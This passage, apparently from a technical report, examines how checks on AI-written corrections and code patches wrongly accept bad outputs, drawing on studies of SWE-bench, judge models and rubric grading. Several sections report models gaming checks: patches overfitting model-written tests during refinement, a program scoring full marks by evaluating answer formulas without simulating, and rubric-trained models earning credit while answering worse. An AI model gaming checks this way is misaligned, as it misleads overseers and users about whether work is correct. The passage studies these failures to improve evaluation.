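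Iyengar's data suggest that the split between easy and hard prompts is realistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average solve rate of 27 per cent on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 per cent of them. Using the measured solve rate for each problem, the figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

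The false-accept rate, f, can also change with the reviser. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong solutions from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. A builder who measures f on one reviser and then switches to a stronger one may therefore underestimate the new rate. The accepted corrections can still get better overall, since a stronger reviser also raises q.

Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem if the same wrong answers keep passing. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a set of 500 MATH problems passed at least six of eight judge models. Taking a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct ones. This happened with real judges on the MATH problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

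The most direct evidence on preference pairs comes from *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Developers often build pairs for mathematics by sampling many solutions to a problem, then pairing one that passes an automatic check with one that fails. Rao and colleagues grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce a passing solution, and had human experts judge a sample of the passing solutions.

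| Judged wrong by | Passed within 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The experts judged that nearly half the solutions that took five to eight attempts should not have passed. Rao and colleagues describe the typical case as a lucky guess, with a right answer but faulty reasoning. Both judge models' figures also rise with the number of attempts, but they are roughly half the experts' figures or less, so a builder relying on either model would have thought the dataset much cleaner than it was.

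Rao and colleagues propose stopping after two attempts. If both fail, the model receives its failed solution and the reference answer, and writes a correction. To catch corrections whose reasoning doesn't actually lead to the known answer, they remove the final answer and have the model work it out again from the remaining steps. They keep the correction only if the new answer is correct.

On Llama-3.1-8B, this method produced 6,197 pairs, and training on them gave an average of 22.2 on five mathematics benchmarks. Sampling 16 solutions per problem produced more pairs (16,241) but a lower score (20.7). False accepts may not explain the whole difference, because a solution that a model produces only once in 16 attempts is also unlike what it normally writes and harder to learn from. The re-derivation step is also weak because the model that wrote the flawed steps determines what follows from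 them.

### When one model writes both the patch and the test

A newly reported bug usually has no test, so many coding agents have a model write one from the bug report. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that pass such tests are wrong. It used TDD-Bench Verified, which contains 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. The 449 tasks were selected because their developer-written tests fail before the developer's fix, pass after it and exercise the relevant code (*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, 2025).

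For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same language model. The developers' tests stayed hidden until the end. When a patch failed the generated test, a refinement loop showed the model the test and error logs and let it change the patch or the test, up to 15 times.

| Model and stage | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests | Share |
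|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with refinement | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, with refinement | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

The rise of only three or four points in the totals understates how many of the new passes were wrong. Refinement made 22 more patches pass for each model, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests. Claude's net gain was five tasks rather than eight, because one of its eight successful patches had already passed the withheld tests before refinement, and refinement broke two other patches that had been correct.

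Ahmed and colleagues tried telling the model only whether its patch had passed the generated test, without showing it the test. Fewer patches then passed, but 8 of Claude's 14 new passes and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the withheld tests, so a pass-or-fail signal was enough to make patches overfit the generated test.

One task came from the web framework Django, whose admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. The bug report gave one example, `{"foo": "bar"}`, and the generated test checked only that example. After refinement, the patch converted values to JSON and showed an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. It failed the developers' test, which included a value that cannot be converted and expected Django to display it anyway. Both the patch and the generated test were written as if the report's example were the whole requirement.

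The leap-year function from the first section shows how a patch and its tests can share a misreading. Suppose a model writes a patch that counts a year as a leap year only if it is divisible by four and not by 100. If the same model writes a test using the same rule, it may well include the year 2000, but it will give the expected result as False. The wrong patch passes this test, and a correct one would fail it. Adding more tests from the same model won't help, because they all use the same wrong rule. A judge model that shares the reviser's error about the Everest route has the same problem.

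Writing tests after the code can make this worse. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) compares tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code with tests they wrote independently. Those written after seeing the faulty code tended to repeat its errors and detected only 14 per cent of faults, significantly fewer than the independent tests.

*Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests that a test's expected results matter more than its inputs. When a model wrote both, its solutions scored up to 40 per cent higher on its own tests than on the benchmark's. When the model supplied only random inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected results, its solutions scored at most 5 per cent higher. Self-written tests still caught some mistakes, so they are useful for filtering. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written test suites caught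 at most about 30 per cent of faults, even when the model received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often patches disagreed with the developers' tests, which can also be wrong. They did not determine how often the patch was at fault and how often the test was.

### Whether the fault is gone and whether anything else broke

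A reproduction test checks that the reported fault is gone. It should fail on the original program and pass on the patched one. A regression test checks that the patch hasn't broken something that already worked, so it should pass on both. In the leap-year example, the test for 1900 is a reproduction test, and a regression test for 2000 would have caught the patch that excludes every century year.

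A patch can pass a perfect reproduction test and still break something else. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their refinement experiment with the developers' own tests for the bug, which an agent would not normally see. Of the patches that passed these tests, 13 of 223 for Claude (5.8 per cent) and 22 of 194 for GPT-4o (11.3 per cent) failed regression tests. These rates are much lower than with generated tests, but they come from tasks where the model had the best available description of the fix.

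A reproduction test may also be poor at telling good patches from bad ones. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on pools of candidate patches. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix in 59.3 per cent of tasks, but they also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9.2 per cent. The second figure depends on how many patches are in each pool, but the gap suggests that trying a check on one wrong answer and one right one is not enough to judge it.

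The easiest way to write a regression test is to record what the original program does, but if the recording includes the fault, a patch that fixes the fault will fail the test. Wu and colleagues report this problem with UnsatGuided, a method that adds generated tests during repair. The method reduced newly introduced breakage in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but made incomplete fixes more complete in two cases and less complete in two others.

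For preference data, the corresponding questions are whether the correction removed the flaw in the original response and whether it preserved what was right. Checking only the flagged sentence can show only whether the flaw is gone. Comparing the correction with the rest of the original can show whether the correct material survived, provided the comparison does not penalise the intended change. New material needs a separate check. In the Everest example, a list of the original's correct claims would not catch the invented North Ridge route, because that route was not in the original answer. Applying this distinction to prose is an inference, since these experiments used only code.

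### Faults in the check itself

Many SWE-bench results relied on a faulty parser, the short program that extracts each test's name and result from the log printed when the benchmark runs its tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the parser often failed when a test's entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded a line of description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test.

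Correcting the parser changed the list of required tests for 54.2 per cent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 54.7 per cent in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Most of these changes did not affect whether a patch passed, but 79 patches in Verified and 64 in Lite had wrongly counted as passing. Preference pipelines also use parsers to extract a final answer from a response or a verdict from a judge model's text. In Zhang's revision experiments, the scoring program marked answers wrong when it could not parse them.

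Yu and colleagues also added tests for cases the existing ones didn't cover. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data, but its test covered only data missing from both variables at once, so a patch that broke when only one variable had missing data could pass. The added tests revealed gaps in the original tests for 36 tasks, including 26 in the set that developers had already screened by hand. Together with the parser errors, these gaps had let 345 wrong patches pass.

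*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, used a model to write new tests for all 500 Verified tasks, including tests for lines that the old ones never ran. The model then wrote wrong variants of each reference fix that still passed the tests, and further tests to reject them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

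Tests aimed at plausible mistakes exposed wrong patches in more tasks than tests aimed at unexecuted code. The model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Tests covering the unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and tests built from wrong variants raised it to 251. This suggests that builders of preference data could test their acceptance check by writing some convincing wrong corrections and seeing which ones pass.

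Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. The researchers inspected the added tests by hand and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required some incidental detail of the reference fix, as a test might if it checked the exact wording of an error message. They rewrote or removed those requirements before reporting the results above. The paper reports this as a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent, but that figure is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that failed. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, so the other 501 rejections come from the repaired tasks and depend most heavily on the repairs having worked.

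A check can also reveal its own answer. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for a suite of programming tasks. Of these, 24 failed correct work and only two passed incorrect work, but one of the two was serious. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, and the specification included formulas for the exact solutions to the test cases. A 134-line program got full marks by evaluating those formulas without simulating anything. Checklist items that reveal part of the answer, like some in *REFINEBENCH*, allow the same shortcut.

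OpenAI carried out the largest review of this kind on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks that it had itself recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), the company estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. It sorts the faults into four main categories:

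- Overly strict tests require details that the task description never mentions, so they reject working solutions.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests miss part of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

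The review began with an automated filter, which examined each task's instructions, tests and past attempts and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming a view from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent).

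Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in this way, so both figures could leave out faults that the filter missed. The filter is most likely to miss low-coverage tests, because a task that wrongly passes solutions produces no suspicious failures. The two reviews also disagreed most about these tests, which were the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1 per cent according to the agent-assisted review. In a preference dataset, these are the faults that cause wrong corrections to be labelled as chosen.

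### Keeping a check held out

To estimate how many accepted corrections are wrong, the builder should set aside a check before generating any corrections. The check's results must stay hidden too, because the models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment overfitted even to a test they could not see.

The expected results should come from somewhere other than the reviser. Wu and colleagues point out that withholding a test keeps it separate from the search, but doesn't help if the test and the patch are based on the same misreading. A reference answer or a knowledgeable person is the best source. If neither is available, a different model can work out the expected results from the prompt without seeing the correction, although an ambiguous prompt may mislead both models in the same way.

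Before relying on the check, the builder should run it on corrections already known to be right or wrong. The right ones should include good answers that differ from the reference, and the wrong ones should be convincing. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a similar rule when it adds tests to training tasks. It keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it, along with every other patch that the audit has not labelled a false accept. Those labels need checking too. When two of the paper's researchers reviewed 15 patches labelled false accepts, one judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other 12.

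The trial also has to be large enough to estimate f precisely. If 20 of 100 wrong corrections pass, the 95 per cent interval for f runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. With a q of 0.1 and no false rejects, anywhere from 46 down to 28 per cent of accepted corrections could then be correct. The trial prompts should be as hard as the real ones, and a new reviser needs a new trial.

The builder should record how many attempts each accepted correction took and run the held-out check separately on early and late passes. If the late passes are much worse, as they were for Rao and colleagues, limiting attempts will remove a larger share of the bad pairs than of the good ones. The builder should also keep the raw output and count how many items the check evaluated, because a parser error can look like a pass.

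A held-out check loses its value once its results shape the dataset. If the builder discards every correction that fails, the rest have already passed, so running the check again will reveal nothing about the errors that remain. If the builder rewrites the reviser's instructions in response to the failures and generates new corrections, the check is helping to produce the corrections it is meant to test. Either way, the builder should report the original failure rate and use fresh items to assess the revised dataset.

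## Checking corrections that cannot be executed

A dataset builder has no tests to run on advice or explanations, so they need another way to check corrections, such as a reference answer, trusted sources, a checklist or a judge model.

An invented medical example shows how these checks differ. An otherwise healthy adult takes a cold and flu sachet at bedtime and asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets are safe in a day. The original answer is: "Take two tablets up to six times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. Your sachet probably contains paracetamol too, so count it as one of those doses." A reviewer flags "six times" because the limit is four. The reviser writes: "Take one or two tablets up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. Never take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and ask a pharmacist if you don't feel better soon."

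The revision corrects the number of doses but drops the warning about the sachet. Some sachets contain 1,000 mg of paracetamol, so someone who follows the new advice could take 5,000 mg in a day, above the limit of 4,000 mg. The correction is wrong for this user, although every sentence in it is standard advice.

| Check | Oracle | Verdict on the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A pharmacist's short reply: "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" | Pass: the limit matches |
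| Claims against sources | Official health advice on paracetamol and colds | Pass: the sources support every claim |
| Checklist | Five yes-or-no items for this prompt, with a pass mark of four | Pass: only the item about the sachet fails |
| Judge comparing both answers | The judge model's own knowledge | Pass: the judge picks the revision |
| Preservation | The correct statements in the original | Fail: the sachet warning is gone |

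A fuller reference answer or a stricter pass mark would have caught the omission, so how each check is set up matters as much as which check is used.

### Matching a reference answer

The builder first has a knowledgeable person answer the prompt, ideally before the reviser writes anything. A model then compares the correction with that answer. Two good answers to a prompt rarely use the same wording, so the builder has to define what counts as a match.

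*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) counts an answer as correct if it means the same as the reference, gives more or less detail, or is vague but right. An answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, leaves out something relevant or invents something. A model applying these rules to 500 facts classified short answers correctly about 92 per cent of the time and long ones 94 per cent. But the rules don't specify when "less detail" becomes a relevant omission, and the sachet case depends on that distinction.

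A scoring scale has the same problem. The instructions in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) require a complete answer for a score of five but allow "very minor omissions" for a four. A builder who accepts fours relies on the judge to correctly identify which omissions are minor.

Judges also misread answers when they have a reference to compare them with. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of user memory, a linguist examined the cases where a judge model disagreed with human annotators. One judge made errors on 5.0 per cent of the questions and another, DeepSeek-R1, on 6.2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 mostly followed the scoring rules but often misjudged whether an answer kept the reference's key meaning.

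A typical false accept agrees with the reference on the point the reference covers but is wrong about something else. If the reference gives only the year of the Everest ascent, a correction with the right year would pass even if it wrongly named the North Ridge as the route. The builder can reduce this risk by having the expert list every point that this user needs.

### Checking claims one by one

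Claim-level verification checks the rest of the answer. A model splits the correction into statements that make sense on their own, such as "adults should leave at least four hours between doses of paracetamol". It searches the chosen sources for evidence on each one and labels it supported, contradicted or not covered. A builder might reject any correction with a contradicted claim and send claims the sources don't cover to a person. The sources are the oracle, so an outdated page, or one about another country's law, can support a wrong claim.

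This check would probably catch the North Ridge error, but it can't catch the missing sachet warning, because there is no claim to look up. It can also reward true claims that don't address the prompt. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a training reward that gives such claims the same credit as relevant ones, so a model can raise its score by making them.

The arithmetic in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) shows how padding helps. Part of its reward is a precision score:

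precision = F / (T + 1)

The factuality score is F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 5/6, or 0.83. Adding five true but useless claims raises the score to 10/11, or 0.91. It also raises a second part of the reward, log(1 + F), which rewards detail. To counter this, a third part gives credit only if a model judges the answer better than one from a reference model. A builder using claim checks needs a similar test of relevance.

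Citations need separate treatment because attribution (whether a source supports the text) can improve while the answer gets worse. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on answers with citations could make its answers less correct than fine-tuning on the same data without them. The method in *GenerationPrograms* (2025) greatly improved attribution, but with some loss of correctness.

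### Checking what the revision kept

A reviser can get perfect attribution by deleting everything that is hard to support. Gao and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 when they built RARR, a system that searches for evidence about a model's statements and revises the unsupported ones. They scored attribution and preservation separately, where preservation is how much of the original survives. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, credits them with introducing the idea and lists their edit-distance measure as one of two in frequent use:

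preservation = 1 − (character edits needed to turn the original into the revision / length of the original)

If the result is negative, the score is zero. The measure takes little compute and needs no judge, but it counts every character equally. Losing a safety warning lowers the score no more than losing a pleasantry of the same length, and a harmless rewording can lower it more than either. Many of CLAIR's revisions, which averaged about 1,100 edits, would score badly whether or not they lost anything important.

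A builder who cares about correctness can instead run the claim check on the original, keep the supported claims, and count how many of them appear in the revision. The paracetamol answer made four claims, about the size of a dose, the number of doses, the gap between them and the sachet. Only the number of doses was wrong, and the revision keeps two of the three correct claims. A person or a judge then decides whether the loss matters, because a good revision may drop a true but irrelevant remark. Using this as an acceptance check for preference pairs is an inference from how the two methods work.

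The invented North Ridge route would not lower a count of this kind, so the builder still needs a separate check on new material.

### Writing and scoring a checklist

A checklist, or rubric, turns the requirements of one prompt into yes-or-no items. Models can draft the items from a reference answer. In Lee and colleagues' work, models drafted most of the items this way, and experts judged 96.1 per cent of a sample of 854 items appropriate. But a list of appropriate items can still omit the most important requirement.

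A judge model marks each item, and the builder usually adds up the weights of the items met and divides by the total weight. Wrong corrections can get through at either step.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. On medical answers, GPT-5 wrongly credited 4.4 per cent of all the items it graded, GPT-4o-mini 10.3 per cent and Qwen3-30B-A3B 37.1 per cent. These totals include items that the answers met, so the share of unmet items that passed must be higher.

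Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items from their training runs. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound item. In 35 per cent, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a loosely related claim. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Builders should therefore split compound items and word them narrowly. "Tells the user to count the paracetamol in the sachet" is harder to credit by mistake than "mentions other medicines".

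Adding up the items causes a different problem, because meeting easy items can make up for missing a crucial one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect. The researchers made predefined edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. They compared the usual sum with a version that groups related items and gives credit only if the answer meets every item in the group. Another version, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

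| Edit to the answer | Usual sum | Grouped items | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved each score by about one point. Under the usual sum, deleting the key advice changed the score no more than rewording the answer did. ProRubric lowered the score more for the deletion, but still only slightly. For an acceptance check, it is safer to make the crucial items compulsory. If the dose limit and the sachet must both be right, the paracetamol revision fails regardless of how many other items it meets.

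### When a model learns the checklist

The effects are much larger when a model trains against a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini marking the rubric items. At regular intervals, they looked at the items for which the model had just started getting credit. The share of these items that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent over the run. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

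The stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. When the three leading models used the rubric to compare answers, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6 per cent went to verifying facts or ruling things out.

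*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the training never used. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the clinicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. Cutting answers by 42 per cent barely changed the score on the clinicians' criteria, so length was not the main cause. ProRubric raised that score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

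The reversal did not occur in creative and other writing tasks, where judges who saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model. A reviser that makes a single correction without ever seeing the checklist is also under far less pressure to satisfy it than a model that trains on it for 300 rounds. Showing the reviser the failed items, or retrying until the correction passes, probably brings back some of that pressure, as it did for code.

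The builder can test for this with a few independently written, held-out criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests another measure, the share of criteria that the usual judge marks as met but a stronger judge from a different model family rejects. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so a rise in this share when the reviser or its instructions change is more informative than the share itself.

### Asking a judge which answer is better

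A judge model can compare the original response and its revision without a reference or checklist, and a reward model can do so by scoring each one. Both models rely on what they learned in training. The better response may still be wrong. For example, if the original allows 6,000 mg of paracetamol a day and the revision allows 5,000 mg, both exceed the daily limit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs of short answers that differed by one planted error. The questions came from sources including medical and legal exams. On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges scored above 90 per cent on most measures. The researchers also built 139 harder pairs without using the judges' mistakes to select them.

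| Judge | All hard pairs | Invented fact | Missing qualification | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 36.7 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every column but the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, but when one answer lacked an important qualification, it usually preferred that answer. There were only 30 such pairs, and the 95 per cent interval for Sonnet's score is 23 to 52 per cent, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, no judge scored above 57 per cent on these pairs, and a missing qualification was also the problem with the sachet.

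Newer judges may do better, but accuracy also depends on which model writes the errors. GPT-4o planted the errors in the main set. On a set written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with errors rated equally subtle, scores were up to 40 points lower. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, reports that errors models make naturally are harder to detect than those they make on instruction. A builder should therefore test the judge on real mistakes by the reviser, because planted ones may overstate the judge's accuracy.

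Judges can also miss errors in long answers. For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put similar true statements in the same places in the paired responses. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses got longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those at either end. A Skywork reward model was less affected by length but was best at finding errors near the end. Showing the judge the changed passages alongside the full answers might reduce the effects of both length and position, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

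The same benchmark includes pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Most reward models that output only a score chose the correct solution about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out its reasoning first, reached 90.2 per cent. A judge that works through each step is probably better for checking explanations with several steps.

Judges that assess one answer at a time can err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, about 60 to 65 per cent of the errors by the three best judges were false accepts. Adding judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median verdict of three models never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers picked that judge using the same data, which gave it an advantage.

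### Length, formatting and knowing that an answer is revised

Revisions often look more polished than the originals, and judges reward polish. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a particular kind of formatting from responses and had models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), the version with links 87.3 per cent, and the version with lists 75.8 per cent.

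A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from very little data. The researchers removed every example containing bold text from a training set, then added some pairs in which only the chosen response used it. When these pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The same amount of list data raised its preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent. If a reviser likes to add headings or bullet points, such pairs could easily make up far more than 0.7 per cent of a correction dataset, and every one would label the formatted version as better.

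Extra length can also hide an error. Li and colleagues padded the wrong answers to about twice their length and counted how often a judge chose the right answer both with and without the padding. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right both times for 84.7 per cent of pairs and GPT-4o for 20.4 per cent. These scores are low partly because the subset contains only pairs that at least one judge got wrong.

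Fake references have a smaller effect. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, added invented citations to answers and found that GPT-4o gave the same verdict 79 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when the answers were unchanged.

One experiment tested whether judges score a refined answer differently when they see its refinement history. The effects were small and inconsistent. Average scores rose for four judges, by at most 0.17 points, and fell for two, by up to 0.29. Some judges' preference for their own work had a larger effect. Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while other models gave the same answers an average of 6.58. This is a good reason not to let the reviser judge its own corrections.

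Showing a judge an earlier verdict can influence it more than telling it that it is looking at a revision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6 per cent of them with no extra information and 23.0 per cent when told only that it was looking at a revision. When it also saw the earlier wrong label, it corrected 11.3 per cent.

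In a separate experiment, the researchers showed judges a low earlier score for an unchanged answer, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. This bias produces false rejects. The study did not test high earlier scores, but since GPT-4.1 tended to repeat a wrong label, a judge shown an earlier pass may well repeat it. Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict helped with the labels but not the scores, so it is safer to leave the verdict out.

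The comparison should also hide which response is the correction. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) have a model compare a new response with an earlier one, showing the two in random order without identifying the new one. A builder can also strip the formatting from both responses, run the comparison in both orders, and keep only verdicts that agree.

### Combining the checks

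Requiring a correction to pass every check can discard many correct ones. If four checks each reject 10 per cent of correct corrections, and their mistakes are independent, only 66 per cent of the correct ones survive. The number of wrong corrections accepted may not fall at the same rate, because several checks can miss the same error. The paracetamol revision, for example, passed four checks, and adding a fifth that looked only at the dose would not have changed the result.

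Checks are more useful together when they catch different errors. Claim verification can detect false statements in the new text, and a preservation check can detect what was lost from the old. Required checklist items can cover the flagged error and the user's particular circumstances. A blind comparison can then catch a revision that is accurate but less useful than the original.

To test the combination on corrections known to be right, the builder can make edits like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Deleting a vital qualification or inserting a false detail should turn a pass into a fail. Adding bold text or true but irrelevant sentences should not improve the result. If a good answer still passes without its sachet warning, the check needs more work before it labels any training data.

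## Finding wrong corrections that passed

Once a wrong correction passes its acceptance check, nothing in the dataset distinguishes it from a correct one. Program repair has the same problem with overfitting patches, and over the past decade researchers in that field have built detectors that predict whether a patch that passed every test is correct.

Some detectors compare the patch with the developer's fix. Researchers use these to score repair tools on bugs that have already been fixed. Other detectors don't need the developer's fix, so they can also be used on new bugs, which have no fix yet. For preference data, the choice of detector depends on whether the prompt has a trusted reference answer.

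### Testing a patch against the developer's fix

DiffTGen, which Xin and Reiss published in 2017, searches for an input on which the patched program and the developer's version produce different values. Ye and colleagues studied a simpler method called RGT, for random testing with ground truth. It works in three steps:

1. A test generator invents inputs, runs the developer's fixed program on them, and records what the program does as the expected result.
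2. RGT reruns each test on the fixed program three times and discards any that fail, since their results depend on something other than the code.
3. It runs the remaining tests on the patch. If any test fails, RGT labels the patch overfitting.

Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches from 14 repair tools. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of the patches overfitting and 257 correct. Two generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, produced about 4.5 million tests. RGT flagged 274 of the 381 overfitting patches (72 per cent), while DiffTGen flagged 143 (38 per cent). DiffTGen did worse largely because it compares only values, whereas RGT also detects when one program raises an error and the other doesn't.

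Both methods can detect a wrong patch only if their generated tests trigger the faulty behaviour. One of the projects, Closure, is a JavaScript compiler that needs complicated inputs, which the generators rarely produced. On Closure, RGT flagged only 9 of 37 overfitting patches and DiffTGen flagged none. Passing RGT on such a project is therefore weak evidence that a patch is correct.

RGT also flagged 16 of the 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong, and the people who had assigned them agreed. Two of the mislabelled patches came from the tool CapGen, which chose the right statement to fix a bug in a general Java utility library but inserted it one or two lines too early. On ten of the generated inputs, the patched program ran out of memory, which a reader comparing the two versions would probably not foresee.

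The other six were false alarms. Ye and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 2.3 per cent, or 6 of 257, but 160 of those patches were identical to the developer's and so could not fail. Among the 97 written differently, the rate was about 6 per cent. This rate is more relevant to text, because a good correction almost never matches the reference answer word for word.

### Why a difference is not yet a verdict

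The six false alarms had four causes. One test set a numerical tolerance to about −1,397, a meaningless value that the code did not forbid. Two patches raised the right error from a different function. Another patch computed a logarithm that differed from the developer's in the fifteenth decimal place, because the developer's version looked up small cases in a table. In the last two cases the developer's fix was imperfect, and one of these patches was arguably better than the fix because it reported an invalid value that the developer's version silently ignored.

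In each case the two programs behaved differently. To decide whether the patch was wrong, someone had to work out whether the input was legitimate and what the program should do with it.

Often nobody can tell whether a patch that passed its tests is correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. When they ran a broader set of the developers' tests, 68 patches failed. Their tool, PatchDiff, generates tests that give different results on the patch and on the developer's fix. It found differences for 260 of the 877 patches. They inspected 77 of these cases and judged 22 patches incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

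If those 77 cases are typical of the 260, between 74 and 246 patches are wrong, or 8 to 28 per cent of everything that passed, depending on how the uncertain ones turn out. A builder who counted every difference as an error would report nearly 30 per cent, and one who counted only confirmed errors would report about 8. Reporting either figure alone would be misleading. Most of the gap between them comes from requirements that nobody wrote down.

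Reference answers raise the same problem. Suppose a correction gives the height of Everest as 8,849 metres, following the survey that China and Nepal announced in 2020, and the reference gives 8,848, following an older survey. An automatic comparison would rightly flag the pair, but rejecting the correction because of the mismatch would be a mistake.

### Comparing patterns of behaviour

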